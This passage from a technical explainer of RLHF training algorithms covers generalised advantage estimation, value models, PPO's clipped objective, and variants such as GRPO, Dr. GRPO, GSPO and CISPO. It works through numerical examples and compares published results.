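Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. RLHF normally sets $\gamma$ to 1. The value after the last token is zero because no reward remains. The four TD errors are therefore 0.1, −0.6, 1.2 and 0.4. They add up to 1.1, which is the final reward minus the first prediction, so the TD errors divide the answer's overall advantage among its tokens. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.9 would multiply every token's gradient by 1.1, even the second token's, whose TD error is negative.

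The TD error averages to the true advantage if the value model is exactly right. In ordinary RLHF, transitions are deterministic, so each TD error then equals the advantage without averaging. Any errors in the value model enter the gradient directly.

### Generalised advantage estimation

We can rely on the value model less by waiting longer before consulting it. Adding up $k$ TD errors gives an estimate that uses $k$ real rewards and only then a prediction, because the predictions in between cancel:

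$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates sum to $\lambda^l$. The average therefore simplifies to

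$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, credited the formula to earlier work and supplied a general analysis of it. At $\lambda = 0$ it reduces to the single TD error $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$ it becomes the sum of all the rewards from token $t$ on, minus $V(s_t)$, which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. For the four-token answer it gives:

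| Token | Value before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only $\lambda = 0$ discourages the second token. The higher values encourage it because this answer recovered. If the predictions are right, most answers that reach the same point end badly, and the average over many samples discourages the token at any $\lambda$. With a higher $\lambda$, the estimate from a single sample depends more on chance.

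The coin-flip example from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. An answer consisted of 1,000 fair coin flips, one of which decided a reward of 0 or 1. If flip 900 decides the reward, the variances of the gradient estimates for the other 999 flips add up to 62.4 with REINFORCE and a baseline of 0.5. A perfect value model predicts 0.5 until flip 900 and the exact outcome afterwards. With $\lambda = 1$, it removes the noise only from the last 100 flips, so the total is still 56.2. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the total falls to about 0.58, because only the flips shortly before flip 900 still have much noise. With $\lambda = 0$, the total is zero.

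Now suppose the value model is useless and predicts 0.5 everywhere. With $\lambda = 0$, every TD error is zero except the last one, so flip 900 gets no gradient, however much data is collected. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it gets 0.6% of its true gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the same as REINFORCE's, noisy but right on average. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more samples can overcome variance, whereas a biased gradient can lead training to a policy that isn't even a local optimum.

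In the experiments, simulated robots learned to walk and to stand up. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and $\lambda = 0$ did badly. But when a two-legged robot had to get up off the floor, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ gave about the same results.

The discount factor $\gamma$ also trades bias for variance. A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the value model is perfect, because the algorithm is maximising a discounted reward. A $\lambda$ below 1, by contrast, causes bias only to the extent that the value model is wrong.

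Language models are usually trained with a $\lambda$ of about 0.95, carried over from earlier reinforcement learning work, which gives little weight to TD errors more than 20 or so tokens ahead. Stiennon and colleagues used this setting for summaries of up to 48 tokens, where the last token's TD error still has a weight of 9% in the first token's advantage. In an answer of 1,000 tokens that weight is practically zero, so the early tokens' advantages depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

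### Training the value model

The trainer fits the value model by regression, minimising the squared difference between its prediction at each token in the batch and the sum of the rewards that followed. Schulman and colleagues computed each batch's advantages before fitting the value model to that batch, because fitting it first would add bias. If the value model fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and there would be no signal for updating the policy.

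In RLHF the value model is itself a large language model, with a final layer that outputs one number per token instead of next-token probabilities. In some implementations for games and robots, the policy and value model share most of their parameters. Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate so that large early updates to the value model would not damage the pretrained policy.

They also started the value model as a copy of the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT. A reward model has already learned to judge text, but its outputs partway through an answer mean little, because its training loss applies only to the final token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models, lists these outputs for one summary. The full summary scored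 0.65, but most of the outputs before the end lay between −7 and −2. A value model copied from this reward model will at first underestimate most partial answers by several points.

One remedy is to start training the value model before the policy. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) reports that the policy gradients were harmful until the value estimates were accurate enough. Its training runs lasted 20,000 steps, including a 5,000-step warm-up for the value model.

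### Reusing a batch

A value model does nothing about stale samples. Importance sampling corrects for them by weighting each sample by how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi_\theta$ is to produce it than the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

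The importance ratio divides by the old probability, which cancels the rate at which each answer appears in the batch. When the toy policy had moved from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C to 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47, the plain average over the old batch gave −0.02 for C's logit instead of the correct 0.30. The importance ratios are 0.86 for A, 0.33 for B and 2.35 for C. Weighted by these ratios, the average is 0.5 × 0.86 × 1 × (−0.47) + 0.2 × 2.35 × 2 × 0.53, or 0.30.

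The correction is right on average, but it only reweights answers that are in the batch. Suppose a batch of three draws is A, A and B, where A's advantage is slightly positive and B's is negative. If the trainer keeps taking gradient steps on the reweighted batch, the policy ends up always answering A, which earns a reward of 1, and never samples C, which earns 2.

Long answers bring a further difficulty. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 145, and one such answer can dominate a batch. PPO therefore gives each token its own ratio:

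$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Token ratios are much less extreme than ratios for whole responses, but they correct only for the change in the policy's probability of choosing each token, not for the change in its probability of writing the text before that token.

### The trust region

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how much harm this omission can do. They started from an exact identity, in which the new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's plus the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states and actions of the *new* policy. The trainer has no samples from those states. Replacing them with states that the old policy visited gives what the paper calls a surrogate objective:

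$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\right]$$

At the old parameters, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true objective, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. To find out how small, they proved a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward $J$:

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + L(\theta) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

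The right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ if the policy doesn't change, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. Since it is a lower bound on the new policy's performance, maximising it guarantees that no update makes the policy worse.

The guarantee is too conservative to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600, so even a divergence of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 40 units of reward. With $\gamma = 1$, as in RLHF, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average divergence between the old and new policies, which defines the trust region. TRPO is based on the theorem but lacks its guarantee, although Schulman and colleagues found that it tended to improve steadily in practice.

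*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models, with prompts as the states and whole answers as the actions. The policy then has no influence on which states come up, so the surrogate would have no error to bound if the advantages were exact. The reason for taking small steps is then sampling noise, as in the batch that lacked C.

TRPO is awkward to use with large networks. For each update, it approximates the limit with a quadratic function and finds the best step with the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs information about curvature as well as slope. TRPO also doesn't work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a policy and value model that share parameters.

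### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to get the same stability from ordinary gradient steps. Instead of limiting the divergence, they changed the objective so that it stops rewarding large changes:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

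The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. When the ratio is outside this range and the clipped product is smaller than the unclipped one, the objective does not change with the ratio, so the sample contributes no gradient.

The advantage can be positive or negative, and the ratio can be below, inside or above the range, so there are six cases. Answers C and B cover all six. C has an advantage of +1.1 and an old probability of 0.2, and B has an advantage of −0.9 and an old probability of 0.3.

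| Answer | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.880 | 0.825 | raises C |
| C | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.265 | raises C |
| C | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.320 | 1.320 | none |
| B | 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.630 | −0.720 | −0.720 | none |
| B | 0.27 | 0.90 | −0.810 | −0.810 | −0.810 | lowers B |
| B | 0.39 | 1.30 | −1.170 | −1.080 | −1.170 | lowers B |

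C still gets a gradient when its probability is 0.23. At 0.25, its probability has risen by more than 20%, so the gradient stops. B's gradient also stops once its probability falls below 0.24.

The last row shows why the formula takes a minimum. B is a bad answer, but its probability has gone up from 0.30 to 0.39. This can easily happen because all answers to all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps one answer can accidentally make another more likely. If the objective used only the clipped product, it would be flat at −1.08 and nothing would bring B's probability back down. The minimum is the unclipped −1.17, which still has a slope. The same reasoning applies to the first row, where a good answer has become less likely. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction.

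On the batch of A, A and B, clipping removes the incentive to raise A's probability above 0.60 or to push B's below 0.24. C keeps some probability, so a later batch can include it.

Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, largely because it ended up far worse than random on one task. Clipping with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. They also tried penalizing the divergence between the old and new policies, which scored 0.72 with the best fixed penalty and 0.74 with one adjusted automatically to reach a target divergence. The policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence about the best $\varepsilon$ for a language model, though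 InstructGPT also used 0.2.

### Where clipping does little

At the start of each batch, the new and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The first step therefore uses the ordinary policy gradient with advantages, and clipping has no effect until the second step. Lambert notes that some implementations can omit the clipping logic, which makes them very close to plain policy gradient methods. Omitting it is safe if they make only one update per batch.

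*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's heavy computation. The approximation is loose because clipping doesn't keep the ratio inside the range. If a large step takes C from 0.23 to 0.30, its gradient becomes zero, but clipping doesn't pull it back to 0.24. Gradients from other samples can move it even further.

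The range is also relative, so it treats rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but one with a probability of 0.001 loses its gradient at 0.0012. At 20% per batch, the rarer token would need about 34 batches to reach 0.5, even if it appeared with a positive advantage in every batch. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a chain of reasoning.

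### The four models

In RLHF, PPO works with four models, each usually a large language model:

| Model | Changes during training? | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Writes the answers |
| Value model | Yes | Predicts future reward at each token |
| Reward model | No | Scores finished answers |
| Reference policy | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |

The software can record the old policy's probabilities for the sampled tokens once and reuse them for every update on the batch. The ratio uses nothing else from the old policy, so the software doesn't need to keep that policy as a fifth model.

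Memory is a constraint. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs but still had to keep the reference policy and the reward model in CPU memory when training a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The models don't have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The smaller models saved computation, and their larger reward models had been unstable in training, which made them poor starting points for a value model.

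### Rewards token by token

The reward model gives one score for a finished answer, while GAE needs a reward for every token. The standard solution, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also uses, is to put the whole score on the final token $T$ and charge the KL penalty as the answer goes along:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

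The tokens' log-ratios add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer, so the total is the same penalised reward as before. Splitting the penalty by token means that a token's advantage reflects only the penalties on that token and later ones. A token's penalty is negative, in effect a bonus, if the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference policy did. The average penalty over the tokens the policy might have sampled, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is never negative.

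The penalty therefore grows with length. If the divergence averages 0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, a 50-token answer loses 0.05 points and a 1,000-token answer loses 1 point. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) raises the concern that this could make reasoning models less likely to learn to write long chains of reasoning.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, early tokens would receive less credit for the final score, and a policy could get a higher return by finishing sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive less than 1% of the score. According to Lambert, $\gamma$ is usually set to 1 because RLHF is meant to improve the whole answer, not individual tokens.

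Choosing $\beta$ takes some trial and error. InstructGPT used 0.02, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% after each batch, raising it if the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it if the policy was too close.

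### The sampling policy and the reference policy

The ratio and the KL penalty compare the policy with different earlier versions of itself. The ratio uses the policy that sampled the current batch, which changes with every batch. The penalty uses the reference policy, which normally stays the same for the whole run.

Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.2, and each of ten batches raises it by 15%. The ratio within each batch never exceeds 1.15, so clipping has no effect. After the tenth batch the token's probability is 0.81, about four times its probability under the reference policy. Only the KL penalty reflects this cumulative change: the log-ratio is 1.4, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty subtracts 0.07 points from the reward each time the policy uses the token.

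Clipping therefore can't prevent overoptimisation, since it limits the size of each policy update but not the policy's total distance from the supervised model. For example, in two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, with clipping at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the supervised model. They got a higher penalised reward, which was the training objective, than the other runs. But their summaries had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

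Updating the reference policy during training weakens the penalty for diverging from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model in rounds and measures divergence from the previous round's policy, so each round starts with a penalty of zero, however far the policy has already moved from its starting point.

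### One training step

One step of PPO for a language model goes as follows, with $\gamma = 1$:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample an answer to each from the current policy. Record the log-probability of every sampled token. These numbers serve as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the rest of the step.
2. Score each answer with the reward model. If an answer has no end token, give it a fixed low score instead.
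3. Run the reference policy over the same text and compute the reward $r_t$ of every token.
4. Run the value model over the text and store its predictions $V(s_t)$.
5. Work backwards from the last token, computing $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ and $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. Also add up the rewards from each token on, to get the value model's target $\hat R_t$.
6. Rescale the advantages so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch.
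7. Split the batch into minibatches. For each one, compute the tokens' probabilities under the policy as it now stands, form the ratios $\rho_t$, and take a gradient step that lowers
$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat A_t\big)\Big] + c\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2\Big]$$
8. Repeat step 7 for the chosen number of passes through the batch. Then discard the batch and return to step 1.

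The advantages and targets stay constant during steps 7 and 8, so the policy's gradient comes only through $\rho_t$ and the value model's gradient comes only through $V_\phi(s_t)$. The coefficient $c$ sets the weight of the value loss.

PPO can make several updates from a batch by passing through it more than once or by splitting it into minibatches. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes through each batch with one update per pass, so every answer contributed to four updates. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made a single pass but split each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches. Each answer contributed to only one update, but by the eighth minibatch the model had been updated seven times since generating the answers. Their 256,000 sampled answers made 500 batches and 4,000 updates. With one update per batch of 512, that many updates would have taken about two million answers.

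### Details that can break a run

Ziegler et al. and Huang et al. both switched off dropout. Dropout makes the same network give slightly different probabilities each time it reads the same text, so the ratios would differ from 1 before any update and the KL penalty would be unreliable.

The reward model was trained to score text only at the end token, so an answer that hits the length limit without producing one has no meaningful score. Huang and colleagues give such answers a score of −1, a practice that goes back to Ziegler and colleagues. The fixed score also encourages the policy to finish within the limit, but only if finished answers usually score higher than −1. They may not, because the level of a learned reward is arbitrary. In one example that Huang and colleagues print, a complete summary from a supervised model scored −3.4, so cutting it off would have raised its reward. Shifting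 the rewards beforehand so that human-written answers average zero makes this less likely.

A related mistake can occur before PPO, during supervised fine-tuning. Many programs use the end token to pad the texts in a batch to equal length, and set the training code to ignore padding. The code then ignores the real end tokens too, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

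The rescaling in step 6 makes the size of the policy's updates independent of the reward model's scale, but subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Huang and colleagues also clip the value model's predictions. They limit each new prediction to within 0.2 of the stored one, compute the squared error with and without the limit, and train on the larger of the two. Unlike a ratio, a value is in units of reward, so whether 0.2 is a tight limit depends on the reward model. Their 1-billion-parameter reward models gave scores from about −5 to 8 on validation data, and on that scale a value model would need many batches to correct a large error.

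## How much of PPO does RLHF need?

PPO comes from research on simulated robots and games, where a policy starts out random and one bad update can ruin it. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF is an easier setting and that REINFORCE with a good baseline does better than PPO there. Their evidence is fairly strong for short answers and samples from a nearly current policy, but it doesn't extend to long reasoning or older samples. In those cases, developers still control the importance ratio, and some have gone back to training a value model.

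### The argument for something simpler

The argument rests on four features of RLHF.

**Training starts from a strong model.** Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already taught the policy to write sensible answers. Ahmadian and colleagues note that in earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language tasks, the policy started from random or weak weights.

**Most of the probability sits on a few tokens.** They measured this on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000. After the first token of an answer, the most likely next token held about 60% of the probability and the top 16 held over 90%. They infer that gradient estimates vary little, but this concentration guarantees only about a third less noise per token. If noise is measured by the squared length of a token's gradient with respect to the logits, a token drawn evenly from all 32,000 contributes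 almost 1 on average. When one token has 60% of the probability, the average contribution is at most 0.64. The noise also still adds up over the length of the answer.

**The reward comes only at the end.** A value model has no intermediate rewards to learn from except the KL penalty.

Transitions are deterministic, so treating the whole answer as one action loses nothing from the objective. A value model could still help, since an accurate one would give every token's exact advantage. In practice value models make errors, so using one helps only if its errors do less harm than the noise it removes.

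Ahmadian and colleagues trained the Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Lower values of $\lambda$ gave lower rewards. This is evidence against bootstrapping, or using the value model's predictions in place of future rewards, but not against learned baselines, because PPO with $\lambda = 1$ still subtracts the value model's prediction.

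Clipping also mattered little. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did no harm. But the experiments used only two gradient steps per batch. Every ratio is 1 at the first step, so clipping could affect at most half of the loss terms. InstructGPT made eight updates per batch, so its ratios could move further from 1.

For the main comparison, GPT-4 judged each method's answers against reference answers from the datasets. TL;DR is the task of summarising Reddit posts, and the Pythia models have 6.9 billion parameters. The figures are win rates in percent:

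| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO draws several answers to each prompt, so REINFORCE with one answer per prompt is the closer comparison with PPO. REINFORCE outperforms PPO by 3, 9 and 23 points. The token-level policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no ratio or clipping. It does no better than REINFORCE, so a separate baseline for every token did not help here.

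### Was PPO well tuned?

The 32.0 for PPO on the Llama model looks suspicious. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and a 16-token answer will seldom win that comparison. The choice of judge can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also scored lower on the reward model it was trained to maximize.

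Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, then used $10^{-6}$ for everything. That was the lowest value in both searches, so a lower one might have suited PPO better. The best PPO model from Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues beat human-written summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons. Their judge was GPT-3.5, so the result isn't directly comparable with 67.6, but it suggests that careful PPO can do better than this table implies.

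The experiments also use no models larger than about 7 billion parameters and no human judges. The results are good evidence that RLOO is enough for short-answer RLHF, but weaker evidence that PPO performs badly there.

### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, drops PPO's value model but keeps its token ratios and clipping. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO's success with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples $G$ answers and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

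$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The loss then averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides each token's contribution by the answer's length. Lambert points out one more difference from RLOO: standard GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term and doesn't fold it into the reward.

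*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows that both divisions distort the gradient. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, have the same advantage of −1. Dividing by length pushes each token of the short answer down ten times as hard as each token of the long one, so the policy learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. Among correct answers, it learns to prefer short ones.

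Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, the absolute advantages add up to 1.9 before the division and 7.7 after it if one answer is correct, and to 8 and 16 if eight are correct. The division raises the hard prompt's weight from 23% to 48% of the half-solved prompt's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relays the result that, in the limit of large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO behaves like RLOO with $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ as the objective, where $p$ is the share of answers that are correct. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an extra percentage point is worth five times as much at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%. Some developers may want that emphasis, but the objective is then no longer the expected reward.

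Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions. The advantage is then just $r_i - \bar r$. As the section on REINFORCE noted, this is RLOO's advantage times a constant. Write $b_i$ for the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards. The group mean is $\bar r = \frac{1}{G}\big(r_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)$, so

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for the expected gradient, which with pass-or-fail rewards is $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the pass rate. In the toy case with draws A, A, B and C, the advantages are 0, 0, −1 and 1 under Dr. GRPO; 0, 0, −1.33 and 1.33 under RLOO; and 0, 0, −1.41 and 1.41 under GRPO. Dr. GRPO still has PPO's ratio and clipping, so it matches RLOO exactly, up to the $(G-1)/G$ factor, only until the first update on a batch.

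In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on benchmarks were also much shorter. Liu and colleagues found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

### GSPO and CISPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantage and changes the ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with one number for the whole answer:

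$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping then keeps or drops the whole answer. In the previous section's example, 500 tokens each became 1% more likely, so the answer's ratio was 145, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. If the answer is a good one, GSPO still drops all of it, because Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004. GRPO would keep every token under the upper limit of 1.27 that they used for it. In their runs, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

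Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) argues that a ratio from a single sampled token can't correct for a change of distribution and only adds noise. That overstates the problem, since a single token ratio is noisy but right on average, whereas GSPO's geometric mean of the token ratios isn't an exact correction. The practical case for GSPO is stronger. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's "expert" components. After one update to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts active for a given answer had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO needed a workaround that recorded the old choice of experts and replayed it, while GSPO trained stably without it.

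*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing GSPO's importance weights while keeping its clipping left the learning curves mostly unchanged. That makes sense with limits as narrow as Zheng and colleagues', because multiplying by a ratio between 0.9997 and 1.0004 does almost nothing. GSPO's benefit probably comes from discarding answers whose ratios fall outside those limits.

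Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), goes the other way and never drops a token. It limits the importance weight and leaves the gradient in place:

$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\; \hat A_t\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The "sg" (stop-gradient) means training treats the weight as a fixed number. In the toy case, PPO stopped raising the probability of answer C once it had gone from 0.2 to 0.25, a ratio of 1.25. With an upper limit of 1.2, CISPO would keep raising it, using a weight of 1.2. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. CISPO also loses PPO's safeguard against large changes, because it keeps raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage however far that probability has already moved.

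| Method | Advantage | Ratio | When the ratio is too large or small |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value model, one per token | Per token | No gradient if the token has moved in the favoured direction |
| RLOO | Reward minus mean of the other answers | None | Not applicable |
| GRPO | Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | Per token | As PPO |
| Dr. GRPO | Reward minus group mean | Per token | As PPO |
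| GSPO | As GRPO | One per answer, normalised for length | As PPO, but for the whole answer |
| CISPO | As GRPO | Per token | Limited weight, gradient stays |

### Asynchronous training

Ahmadian and colleagues worked with short answers and two updates per batch. Reasoning models and agents write answers of very different lengths, some tens of thousands of tokens long. If sampling and training take turns, most of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer is finished. Asynchronous systems keep sampling while the trainer updates the policy, so every answer comes from a somewhat older version of the policy than the one being trained. A long answer may contain tokens from several versions.

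The usual safeguard is a cap on the lag. In *DORA* (2026), the trainer may use an answer only if the policy has had at most $K$ updates since the version that generated it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits for the trainer. Methods that compare answers within a group lengthen the wait, because the first answer to finish can't enter training until the slowest one is done.

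Ratios can also differ from 1 even without lag, because of small numerical differences between the sampling and training software. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) cites a finding that PPO's clipping is effective for outdated samples but fails to correct this numerical mismatch.

PPO's clipping rule may contribute to such failures because it never limits the ratio of a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely. The purpose is to let the gradient make such tokens less likely again. But if the sampling software recorded a probability of 0.001 for one of these tokens and the trainer now computes 0.03, PPO multiplies the token's gradient by 30.

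Truncated importance sampling closes the gap by capping the weight, for example at 2. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) implements it with CISPO's update. The alternative is a two-sided mask, which ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a range, whatever the sign of its advantage. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python, with a mask that kept tokens whose ratios were between 0.7 and 6. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its best score on the AIME 2025 competition problems before then was 84.2%. With the mask, training was stable and the score reached 93.5%.

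*Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow fixed range holds back learning on the many reliable tokens, while a wide one constrains the most outdated tokens too little. It proposes adjusting the range according to staleness. *COPC* (2026) corrects the advantages as well as the ratios, because they too come from an older policy. On a search task, its version of asynchronous PPO stayed stable while most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. It still worked with samples 64 steps old and ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

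### The return of the value model

One reason to bring back the value model is that it can evaluate an answer on its own, so training doesn't have to wait for a group of answers. Hou and colleagues' method, Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), samples one answer per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. With the same mask applied to both methods, SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 93.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. Both gains are smaller than those from the mask.

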